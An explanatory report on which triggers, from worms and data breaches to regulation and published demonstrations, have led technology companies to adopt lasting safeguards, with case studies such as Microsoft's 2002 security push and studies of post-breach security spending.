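# What has made technology companies adopt safeguards, and what is likely to move AI developers

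## What counts as a safeguard, and what counts as its trigger?

Software, online platform and AI companies decide, within the law, how much protection to put into their products. Protection costs money, slows releases and can drive users away, so companies often put it off until something forces them to act, such as a computer worm, a theft of customer data, a newspaper exposé, a lawsuit, a new law or an insurer's refusal to renew cover. Similarly, some of the most important safety rules in older industries, such as pharmaceuticals and aviation, came soon after people died.

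Knowing which pressures got other technology companies to act, and how quickly, gives some guide to what will move frontier AI developers. These are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Learning from other companies takes a record of cases, and the record is only as good as the rules for what goes into it. Recording that a company changed its product after an incident can easily mislead readers, because the incident may not have caused the change.

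### Safeguards

A safeguard is a lasting change that a company makes to a product, process or policy to reduce harm, and that requires the company to give up money, engineering time, users or speed. Requiring the company to give something up excludes apologies and advertising campaigns, and requiring the change to last excludes emergency fixes that the company quietly drops a month later. Outsiders can't easily check either condition, because companies seldom publish what they gave up for a safeguard or announce that they have dropped it.

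Companies' responses to pressure differ mostly in how much the company gives up. Five steps cover the range:

1. Statement. The company apologises, promises a review or publishes advice. The product stays as it was, so a statement alone does not count as a safeguard.
2. User tool. The protection works only if someone finds it and switches it on, as with parental controls.
3. Default protection. The protection works without the user doing anything. In July 2021 Instagram began putting new users under 16 into private accounts from the start.
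4. Feature restricted or withdrawn. In April 2024 TikTok said it would suspend TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in the European Union.
5. Development or release halted. The company stops building a product or holds back a finished one. For an AI developer this could mean ending a training run or shelving a model.

The step from user tool to default protection matters more than it may seem to, because a company can publicize a tool that few people use. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) reports figures that Snap, the maker of Snapchat, gave the US Senate, showing that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18, or 0.67%, used parental controls. However, the scale ranks what a company gives up, not how much good the change does. A default that covers a trivial setting may protect fewer people than a well-made tool.

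### Triggers

A trigger is the event or demand without which the company would not have adopted the safeguard when it did. An event or demand that only brought the date forward still counts, even if the company would have made the same change two years later. The lag is the time from the trigger to the date the safeguard takes effect.

Triggers fall into seven classes:

- Attack or breach: someone breaks into a company's systems, or into its customers' systems through its products.
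- Scandal: journalists, whistleblowers or an angry public expose a harm. Snap switched off a feature called Solar System, which showed paying users how they ranked among a friend's friends, amid concern that it made children anxious.
- Lawsuit: people who say the product hurt them, or a government acting for them, go to court.
- Law or regulator: a binding rule, an investigation, or a credible threat of either. TikTok Lite belongs here, because the European Commission had opened an investigation and said it might force a suspension.
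- Commercial gatekeeper: a business that can cut off a company's money, customers or cover, such as an insurer, card network, advertiser, app store or large customer.
- Published demonstration: researchers outside the company show in public how its product can fail or do harm.
- The company's own test results: staff find the problem first. Outsiders usually learn of these cases only if the company tells them.

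One episode can include several classes of trigger. For example, thieves steal data, newspapers report it, customers sue, and a legislature passes a law. If the company changed its product only after the law passed, then the law was the trigger and the theft was part of what led to the law.

### Trigger, cause and publicity

The underlying cause of a harm can be plainly visible, and publicized, for years without anyone acting on it. American drug law in the 1930s is a good case for distinguishing the cause, the publicity and the trigger, because all three left a record.

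The underlying cause was the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which let a company sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. Many people knew the act was obsolete, but a bill to replace it languished in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the history published by the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The bill stalled despite publicity and earlier deaths. The agency exhibited products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic that killed its users slowly and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, and a reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". The agency's head, Walter Campbell, could also list earlier deaths and blindness from the drug dinitrophenol, and deaths from liver damage among people who had taken another drug, cinchophen.

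In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug then sold as tablets and powder. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's chief chemist found the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration had authority to seize the product only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. If Massengill had called the same liquid a "solution", it would have broken no law. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of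 deaths.

Those deaths were the trigger. They got a stalled bill moving and changed what was in it. Ballentine notes that the section on new drugs was added afterwards, to prevent another such case. That section required manufacturers to show the regulator that a drug was safe before selling it, which amounts to a legal version of the fifth step on the scale. Congress would probably have replaced the 1906 act sooner or later, but it is much less clear whether the replacement would have required approval before sale.

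Political scientists call such an occurrence a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, in a book on how issues reach the agenda of the US government. He argued that problems, ready-made policies and political moods develop more or less separately, and that a crisis can open a short window in which advocates join them. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his "potential focusing event" as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. Many disasters lead to no change, and single events tend to have less effect than an accumulation of them.

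In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) goes further and concedes that an earlier, rather mechanical version of the theory was at best incomplete. On this view, events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but they do not create new policies by themselves. The sulfanilamide case mostly fits, though the new-drug section is a partial exception. Kingdon and Birkland were writing about governments, and a company should respond to events faster because it can change a setting without a legislative vote. The point about ready-made policies probably applies to companies too, since an engineering team with a finished design can ship it in the week a scandal breaks.

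It is also a reason to be careful with famous disasters. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. *Thunder From the Canyon*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls the collision "the trigger" for the modern air traffic control system. In the usual account, the collision also led to the FAA itself, which Congress created in 1958 as the Federal Aviation Agency to take charge of the country's airspace.

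The Eisenhower administration was already working on the underlying cause before the collision. Traffic control still worked much as it had when airliners cruised at 160 miles an hour, but jets were coming, and several civilian and military bodies shared the sky. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, outside experts had recommended a large official study of aviation facilities in December 1955. In February 1956, four months before the collision, Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to run it.

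The Grand Canyon collision did speed up Curtis's work. He issued an interim report in April 1957, before finishing the full investigation, and his final report in May proposed the permanent agency. By August, Congress had set up a temporary board to develop a new control system. The administration planned to send Congress a bill for the permanent agency in January 1959. Then two more airliners collided with military aircraft, over Las Vegas in April 1958 and over Maryland in May, killing 61 people in total. Members of Congress introduced bills the day after the Maryland crash, and Eisenhower signed the act creating the agency on 23 August 1958.

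The 1956 collision was plausibly the trigger for the temporary board. The two crashes of 1958 are more likely triggers for the agency itself, though they brought forward by some months a bill that was coming anyway. In both the drug and aviation cases, the deaths prompted Congress to act. The drug makers then had to change what they did, and the trigger for them was the new law.

### Four tests of causation

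Four questions help decide whether an event triggered a safeguard. Did the change come soon after the event, or just before a deadline? What reason did the company give? Did similar companies that the event did not touch make the same change? Had the company planned the change before the event? The last question decides the aviation case, and historians can answer it because Eisenhower's papers are open. Technology companies' papers are mostly closed, so these questions are harder to answer for them, as a case from 2021 shows.

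In September 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, introduced the Age Appropriate Design Code. The BBC's *Children's internet code* notes that companies had a year to comply. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use should set privacy high by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. Fines could reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The compliance period ended on 2 September 2021. Tech Monitor reports that by then Instagram had stopped adults from messaging under-18s who did not follow them, YouTube had said it would turn off autoplay and personalised advertising for under-18s, and TikTok had said it would stop sending notifications to younger teenagers after 9pm.

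The timing of the changes fits the code as their trigger. IAPP's *Tech companies target children's privacy as UK design code looms* (2021), a trade report from 12 August, listed Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snap as having all acted within the past month, and Wood found that the year's new default protections were concentrated in the summer and early autumn. Fortune (2021) pointed to other pressures, including American lawmakers who had been pressing chief executives on child safety and reports of predators exploiting gaps in the platforms' protections. Those pressures could explain why companies acted in 2021, but they do less to explain why several acted within the same few weeks, since only the code set a date for compliance. Because most of the changes came before the code took full effect, the sensible starting point for measuring the lag is September 2020, when companies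 learned the rules and the deadline. That makes the lag about ten or eleven months.

The companies gave conflicting reasons for their changes. Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, denied that any specific regulation was the reason for its changes. Google told the UK Parliament in September 2021 that it had added protections for children and teenagers "to comply with" the code. A TikTok executive, Theo Bertram, had told a parliamentary committee a year earlier that the code was "already changing our business operations", and a Snap executive told the US Senate in 2021 that the company had complied with it. But only five of the 128 public announcements that Wood collected from Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for 2017 to 2024 mentioned any law, and none mentioned the code.

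Neither kind of statement can be taken at face value. Companies have a reason not to credit a law in public, since doing so encourages legislators to pass another, but they also have a reason to appear compliant when giving evidence to a parliament that is considering a further bill. Beeban Kidron, who chairs the children's rights charity 5Rights, told Tech Monitor that the firms "might not like to say so in public" but were all responding to the code. That is plausible, but Kidron was not neutral, and 5Rights is also involved in the research centre that commissioned Wood's study. Bertram's remark is perhaps the most useful of these because it was made before the changes and linked them to the code.

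In principle, the strongest test is to compare affected firms with unaffected ones. Researchers do this with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in the affected group and subtract the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that moved both groups. In 2021 there was almost no unaffected group, because the code covers any service that children in the UK use, including every large platform. Snap also doesn't fit the simple explanation that the code triggered the safeguards. It faced the same code and deadline as the others, but its announcements peaked in 2023, when newer British and European online safety laws were arriving.

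Poki, a smaller company, offers a cleaner comparison. The free gaming site, which has more than 60 million users worldwide, changed its default settings, restricted cookies and ended precise location tracking after 5Rights spent eight months pressing it with evidence that it was breaking the code. Poki made these changes only in the UK, although the company, the games and the evidence of harm were the same everywhere. The obvious difference was the law. This is good evidence that the code could make a company change, but it doesn't show that the code did so at Facebook.

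Almost nothing is public about the companies' prior plans. The four large companies had announced a dozen default protections before 2021, so some of this work was already under way. Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed, and eight replied, none of them fully. Even a plan from early 2020 would not show much about whether the code prompted the changes, because the companies had been arguing with the ICO about the code since 2019 and may have been planning for it.

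The code was very likely the trigger for Google and TikTok, because the dates fit and both companies said as much to Parliament. It is also the most probable trigger for Facebook, but the evidence there is the timing and what its rivals admitted, and a Facebook product plan from before the ICO began drafting the code could overturn that conclusion.

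## Which incidents made software companies build security into their products?

Microsoft's overhaul of its software security between 2001 and 2004 is easier to explain than Instagram's changes for children, because the engineers who ran it have since described who decided what, and when. There is less documentation for Google, Facebook and others, though their announcements show when they made changes.

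### The worms of 2001 and the halt in Windows development

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers on a network. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red began spreading through Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. Steve Lipner, then Microsoft's head of security response, learned of it from a phone call at two in the morning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. Within two weeks Code Red had infected more than 300,000 computers, including some at the US Departments of Defense and Justice. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. It also spread by email and shared folders, and was harder to remove.

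Both worms exploited flaws that were already publicly known. Less than a month before Code Red appeared, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw the worm used, but few customers had installed it, according to Lemos's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*. Microsoft at first treated this as the customers' problem. In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, a company spokesman said that IIS was as secure as its competitors and that Nimda had not hurt companies that had installed all the recommended patches.

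Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on what technology to buy, disagreed. Its analyst John Pescatore recommended that companies hit by both worms "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS", in a bulletin quoted by Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001). Pescatore conceded that rival products had security holes too, but complained that patches for IIS arrived almost weekly and that installing them made the software expensive to own.

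In the two or three weeks after Gartner's advice appeared on 19 September, the Windows division reviewed its security tools, held calls with key customers around the world and announced a programme to help administrators secure their systems. Cherry (2001), in *Get Secure, Stay Secure*, saw Microsoft shift sharply from presenting itself as merely a larger target to accepting a special obligation as the industry's leader.

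The deeper change began in October with a smaller team, the group building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software. The group asked the security engineer Michael Howard to look at some bugs. Howard recalls in Microsoft's anniversary account that the findings led the group to pause development, train everybody and look for more bugs. In December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had written with a colleague, David LeBlanc. Meanwhile, Craig Mundie, a senior executive, was working on a company-wide programme.

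Bill Gates announced Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative to all employees on 15 January 2002. In his memo, reprinted in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features.

Lipner's group then proposed that Windows do what .NET had done. "Nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no," Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine (*Microsoft's Steve Lipner*), yet Microsoft was suddenly shutting down Windows development for February and March. Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security* reports that the company trained everyone by filling a 950-seat room twice a day for five days. Lipner remembers the period as chaotic, with the trainers one step ahead of the developers and methods that were "immature and pretty awful".

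Microsoft planned to stop writing new code for a month, but the halt lasted nearly two. About 8,500 engineers reviewed existing code instead, and Gates put the cost of the wider security effort at more than $100 million, most of it from the halt (Fisher, 2002, *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*). That was a large sum for a safeguard, but only about a week's profit for Microsoft at the time. The effort may even have saved the company money. CERIAS's *What security push?* reports a Microsoft employee's unconfirmed claim that responding to one major flaw often cost close to $1 million.

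### What Slammer and Blaster added

In January 2003, a year after the memo, a worm called Slammer reached 90% of the vulnerable servers on the internet within ten minutes. It used a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, that the company had patched six months earlier. David Litchfield, the researcher who had reported the flaw, estimated that fewer than one in ten users had installed the patch. Lemos reports that Microsoft paused work on the next version of SQL Server while the whole team searched its code, and that the company simplified how it distributed patches.

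Blaster, a worm that struck home and office computers running Windows in August 2003, left customers even less time to install the patch. According to Redmond Magazine's *Security Tops Priorities at Microsoft Partner Conference* (2003), attackers took 321 days after a patch was released to produce Nimda, and 25 days to produce Blaster. If a worm could arrive less than a month after the patch, Microsoft could no longer expect customers to protect themselves in time. Blaster infected about 10 million computers in its first few months, and Microsoft pulled programmers off their normal work to help with support calls.

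Those computers already had a remedy. Windows XP had included a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from the network, since its launch in 2001, but Microsoft had not fully switched it on. Three days after Blaster appeared, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) reported that new copies would ship with the firewall fully on. Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of the company, noted that Microsoft had never before changed the defaults of an existing product. Existing users got the change a year later in a large free update called Service Pack 2. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a Microsoft manager said that computers with the update had a low rate of Blaster infections.

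The 2002 halt was a single event, and Microsoft needed a process that would outlast it. This became the Security Development Lifecycle, a sequence of checks that Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe:

- While designing a product, the team works out what an attacker might want and how the attacker could reach it. Engineers call this threat modelling.
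- While writing code, the team runs tools that scan for common errors, and others that feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks.
- Before release, security staff from outside the product team review the result.
- Engineers take security training every year.

Microsoft made the process mandatory for software that connects to the internet, handles personal data or runs in organisations, which covered almost all its products except those such as games for very young children. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, settled the matter at a meeting in 2004 by telling the other leaders that the discussion was over. The rule took effect on 1 July 2004, almost three years after Code Red.

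### Did the worms or the customers do the work?

In the memo, Gates mentioned the previous year's viruses and the September 11 attacks, but his argument was mostly commercial. Microsoft wanted companies to run their businesses on .NET, and he warned that "all those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software".

Actual losses were still small. Netcraft (2001), a British firm that surveys which software websites run on, counted 131,417 sites that had moved away from IIS by October, about 1.5% of Microsoft's total. IIS's share of all websites rose that month, from 27.5% to 29%. Its share of sites in active use fell, mainly because one large free host started charging. Some big customers may have mattered more than the averages suggest. A rival vendor claimed that IBM had banned IIS from its internet-facing networks, and Netcraft found only three of several hundred IBM sites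 still using it. The large decline came after the memo. IIS peaked at 35% in March 2002 and ended that year below 28%, according to OODA Loop's *There's life left in IIS*.

So Gates acted on a threat. The response to earlier malware supports that reading, because the Melissa and LoveLetter email viruses caused plenty of trouble but led only to piecemeal fixes. The 2001 worms hit IIS, which customers could replace with Apache, a free web server that already ran nearly 60% of websites. The worms still count as the trigger, because Microsoft had made no comparable response to earlier concerns about IIS. Pescatore had worried about it for months, and one insurance underwriter was charging IIS users up to 15% more even before Code Red.

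Microsoft announced the firewall change within days of Blaster, even though most people with a Windows computer at home were not going to replace it. By then the company had a security team with authority and a public promise to keep, and angry users were phoning its call centres. Most likely, the threat of losing customers persuaded Gates to start work on security, and Microsoft then responded to later worms under less commercial pressure because that work had already begun.

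### Did Microsoft's products get safer?

Gates published counts of security bulletins, the notices in which Microsoft announces flaws and their patches. A post on Microsoft's developer site repeats them:

| Product | Period compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale, "critical" or "important" bulletins | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
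| Exchange 2000, an email server | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

Microsoft chose these comparisons and wrote the bulletins, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. It graded the Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively, because it had no formal severity ratings when that product came out. Lipner and Howard called it premature to draw firm conclusions. Even so, the figures for all three products improved, and outsiders found similar improvement. Litchfield, who specialized in finding database flaws, wrote that the first major flaw in SQL Server 2005 appeared more than three years after its release. Lipner cites tests by another researcher, Dan Kaminsky, which found almost a hundred bugs in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010.

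### Encrypted Gmail

Google's case is weaker evidence that an incident led a company to add security, though it looks simpler. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, which anyone on the same open wireless network could otherwise read. Gmail had offered HTTPS since its launch, and in 2008 Google added a setting to keep it always on. On 12 January 2010, Google disclosed that attackers from China had broken into its corporate systems, partly to reach the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. The same day, it began turning on HTTPS for every Gmail user.

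Google had detected the intrusion in mid-December, about four weeks before it made HTTPS the default in Gmail. Cluley, in *Gmail*, wondered whether the timing could be a coincidence. However, Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, doesn't mention the intrusion and writes that Google had spent the previous few months weighing security against speed.

Google had also announced the plan seven months earlier. In June 2009, 37 researchers and academics wrote to its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, asking for encryption by default (The Register, *Google cloud told to encrypt itself*, 2009). Google replied the same day that it was about to test the change on small samples of users (Whitten, *HTTPS security for web applications*, 2009). Unless the tests went badly, it intended to extend the change, "hopefully for all Gmail users".

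Making HTTPS the default would not have stopped the attack. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) describes a break-in at the company and, separately, activists' accounts that intruders had probably entered through phishing or malicious software on the users' own computers, and HTTPS doesn't prevent either kind of intrusion. The attack may well have determined the launch date, which would be enough to make it a trigger, but the safeguard did not originate with it.

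### Firesheep and Facebook

Facebook already encrypted logins, but its site then recognised each user by an unencrypted cookie, a small file that the browser sends with each request. Anyone who copied the cookie from a café's wireless network could act as that user. Security specialists had known this for years. In October 2010 Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that made the attack easy for people with no technical skill. Butler and Gallagher (2010) explained in *Firesheep* that they wrote it because companies had known about the problem and ignored it.

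Three months later, on 26 January 2011, Facebook let users turn on encryption for their whole session. Rice (2011), in *Building More Secure Applications for Users*, said it would help on "a public internet access point or wifi network", which is where Firesheep worked. Other events that month may also have prompted the change. Threatpost (2011) reported that internet providers in Tunisia had been stealing Facebook passwords on a huge scale during the uprising there, and that Facebook responded by forcing Tunisian traffic onto encrypted connections. Someone had also hacked the page of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, just before the announcement. Facebook tied the announcement to Data Privacy Day.

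Engineers can't add site-wide encryption in a few days, so Facebook must have been working on it before the Zuckerberg hack, and perhaps before the Tunisian attacks became clear. Of the three incidents, Firesheep fits this timing best. The Tunisian attacks probably also influenced Facebook by showing that the danger extended to whole countries.

Facebook took much longer to make encryption the default. About 35% of users turned it on themselves, so most people were still exposed. Facebook began switching everyone over in November 2012 and announced in July 2013 that it had finished, apart from some older phones. Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) gives technical reasons for the delay. Outside developers' games and apps ran inside Facebook's pages, so each developer had to add encryption first, and the company gave them 150 days to do it. Setting up a full encrypted connection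 could also add 600 milliseconds for a user in Jakarta, until Facebook placed equipment closer to its users.

Firesheep suggests that a published demonstration gets companies to act when it lets more people carry out the attack. The warning alone had done little, at Facebook or elsewhere. Litchfield demonstrated the SQL Server flaw at a security conference months before Slammer, but most customers still left it unpatched. Demonstrations can also help attackers. Slammer drew on Litchfield's sample code, and Blaster's author copied an attack program that a researcher had posted online about two weeks earlier.

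### From Snowden to CrowdStrike

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. Google had approved a project the year before to encrypt traffic between its data centres, and it sped up the work after the disclosures began. On 30 October the Washington Post reported that the agency and its British counterpart were tapping the private links between data centres at Google and Yahoo. In November Yahoo promised to encrypt its links by the end of March 2014, and it met that deadline. As far as the public record shows, the disclosures prompted Yahoo to start this work. Google said in March 2014 that all Gmail messages were now encrypted as they moved between its data centres, and that it had made this a priority after the revelations.

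Heartbleed led technology companies to fund a shared safeguard. It was a bug in OpenSSL, free software that much of the web relied on for encryption, and it let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. Researchers disclosed it on 7 April 2014. OpenSSL's volunteer maintainers had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced a fund to which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and about ten other companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The first grants followed at the end of May. The companies could act quickly because the sums were trivial for them and none had to change a product.

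In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to China had forged login credentials and read email at about two dozen organisations, including the US Commerce Department. That November it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to change how it builds and runs its software. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board quoted Gates's 2002 memo and concluded that the company had drifted from it.

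A month later Microsoft expanded the initiative and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The intrusion very likely triggered the original initiative. The cause of the expansion is harder to identify, because Russian hackers had since broken into Microsoft's corporate email, and the company cited both that attack and the board's recommendations.

In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for large companies. This exposed data from AT&T and Ticketmaster, among others, though Snowflake itself was not broken into. The accounts lacked a second login step, such as a code from a phone. Snowflake already offered one but left users to enrol, although insurers had been demanding such logins from their own clients for years. In July Snowflake let customers' administrators require the second step, and from October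 it made this the default for people using newly created accounts. Older accounts were to follow in stages.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent this type of file, which describes new threats, to everyone at once. Five days later it promised to release such files in stages, so that a faulty one would reach a few machines first, and by 6 August it reported that it had added the stages.

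### Fixes that were ready beforehand

The table compares the cases. Its last column gives a judgement of how well the evidence supports the claim that the trigger caused the change.

| Trigger | Safeguard | Lag | Ready beforehand? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red and Nimda, 2001 | Windows development halted for training and review, February 2002 | 7 months from Code Red | Method tried on .NET | Strong |
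| The worms of 2001 to 2003 | Mandatory Security Development Lifecycle, July 2004 | 3 years from Code Red, 11 months from Blaster | No | Fairly strong |
| Blaster, August 2003 | Firewall on by default in Service Pack 2, August 2004 | 12 months | Yes, in Windows XP since 2001 | Strong |
| Google intrusion, December 2009 | Gmail encrypted by default, January 2010 | 4 weeks | Yes, optional and planned as default | Weak |
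| Firesheep, October 2010 | Facebook encryption, optional in January 2011, default by July 2013 | 3 months, then 33 months | No | Moderate |
| Snowden disclosures, June and October 2013 | Encryption between data centres, by March 2014 | Google 9 months, Yahoo 5 months | Google's under way, Yahoo's apparently not | Moderate for Google, strong for Yahoo |
| Heartbleed, April 2014 | Shared fund for open-source security | 7 weeks to first grants | No | Strong |
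| Microsoft email intrusion, July 2023 | Secure Future Initiative, November 2023 | 4 months | No | Strong |
| Review board's report, April 2024 | Expanded initiative, with pay tied to security, May 2024 | 1 month | Built on the existing programme | Moderate |
| Snowflake customer breaches, spring 2024 | Second login step by default on new accounts, October 2024 | 4 to 5 months | Yes, optional | Strong |
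| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Staged release of threat files, August 2024 | Under 3 weeks | Partly, for its main program | Strong |

The Windows firewall, Gmail's encryption and Snowflake's second login step were already finished features. Switching them on or requiring them still took from four weeks to a year. The two slowest changes, Facebook's default encryption and Microsoft's mandatory process, needed work from thousands of people, some of them outside the company.

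It is harder to tell whether an incident caused a change when the company already had the fix ready, as with Gmail, because it may have been about to release it anyway. The firewall is better evidence that incidents cause change, since Microsoft had left it off for almost two years and then reversed itself in three days. Every company in the table changed something, so the table can't show how often an incident leads to a safeguard. Measuring that requires statistical studies of many breached firms, including those that did nothing.

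## Do breaches make firms invest more in security?

Studies that follow hundreds of firms, including those that did nothing after a breach, find that the average firm adds some security afterwards. The increase is usually small, but it is larger when the breach was costly or heavily covered in the press. Breached firms also seem to spend less on research for years afterwards, though the evidence for this is weaker.

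### Ransomware victims and similar organisations

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 US organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020, drawn from Temple University's list of attacks on critical infrastructure. It paired each victim with an organisation of similar size in the same narrow industry that had reported no attack. It used a commercial database to identify which security products all 204 had in 2018, before the attacks, and in 2022, after them.

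The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. This accounts for anything that led both groups to buy more security in those years, and for any gap between the groups in 2018.

Take the four product categories that the researchers consider most important: firewalls, systems that control who can log in, software that protects individual laptops and servers, and tools that collect security records from across a network and flag suspicious activity. In 2018 the average victim had products in 1.31 of these categories, and in 2022 it had products in 1.91. The comparison group went from 1.41 to 1.37. The effect is the victims' change minus the comparison group's change:

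(1.91 − 1.31) − (1.37 − 1.41) = 0.60 − (−0.04) = 0.64

So the victims gained about two core categories for every three organisations, beyond what the comparison group's experience would have predicted. The same calculation works for the other measures:

| Average per organisation | Victims, 2018 to 2022 | Comparison group, 2018 to 2022 | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
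| All categories (of 12) | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Security functions (of 5) | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Total security products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 1.51 | 0.93 |

The five functions are identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding and recovering. They come from a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends to all organisations.

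The standard error indicates how far chance alone could move an estimate. As a rule of thumb, researchers call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The first three estimates meet that threshold, but the estimate for total products does not. (The published averages would give 1.43, slightly less than the regression.) Hajizada and colleagues put little weight on total products because an organisation can own several firewalls that do the same job. That is reasonable, but the sample is also too small to settle whether breaches raise the total. The result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to about three extra products per victim.

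Even after an attack, the average victim covered fewer than half of the five functions. Security investments made after an attack may also help less. Kwon and Johnson (2014), cited by Hajizada and colleagues, found that proactive investments led to fewer later breaches and were more cost-effective.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the attacks. They looked almost identical in 2018, which makes this more plausible, but the study uses only one year from before the attacks, so it can't show whether the victims were already adding security faster. Many victims also don't report attacks, so some of the comparison organisations may have been attacked too. If those organisations also bought more security, the study understates the effect.

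The estimate could overstate the effect because it may include recovery purchases. An organisation that has lost its files has to rebuild its systems, and it may install new firewalls and login software just to get running again. The database records that a product was there in 2022, but not why anyone bought it. A recovery purchase can still be a safeguard if it lasts, but it is weaker evidence that the attack persuaded managers they had been spending too little on prevention. Demands from insurers or regulators may also have triggered some of the purchases.

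The victims also shifted towards large, established suppliers. Those estimates are statistically significant, but they need more caution than the others. By 2022 the average victim had 7.57 products from the largest suppliers but only 6.51 security products in total, so the two totals must have been counted differently.

### Which breaches get a reaction

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, examines hiring instead of products. It matches breaches that firms announced, mostly under US breach notification laws, with about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020, and compares 1,435 breached firms with more than 87,000 that had no recorded breach.

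In the six months after a breach was announced, the breached firm became 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in any given month. Breached firms advertised such jobs in about 25% of months, so the increase was modest, roughly one extra month in fifty. Most of it came in the second quarter after the announcement.

This is better evidence of cause than the ransomware study provides. The two groups' hiring had not diverged significantly before the breaches, and breached firms did not advertise more jobs in unrelated fields. The increase in demand for cybersecurity staff was 3.6 points after hacking and card fraud, but there was no increase after firms lost paper files or portable devices. The figures exclude firms that brought in outside contractors, so the full response may be larger.

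Breached firms were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff, so on average their hiring responded about as much to the legal and publicity problems as to the security problem. After the most widely reported breaches, the likelihood of advertising a cybersecurity job rose by 6.6 points, but there was no significant rise for legal and public relations jobs. Outside the 21 largest breaches, press coverage had little to do with how many records were exposed, so it was not just a stand-in for size. It may still reflect other things that make a breach serious, such as how sensitive the data were.

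The cost of a breach also matters. Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, used a British government survey that asked organisations what they had done since their most disruptive breach of the past year. Of 722 respondents, only 4.2%, or about 30, said they had increased spending on cybersecurity. But most of these breaches were minor. Nearly a third were phishing, in which attackers use fraudulent messages to trick people out of passwords or money, and the average reported cost corresponded to roughly £1,000. Organisations could also respond without spending more, for example by updating software or changing who had access to what.

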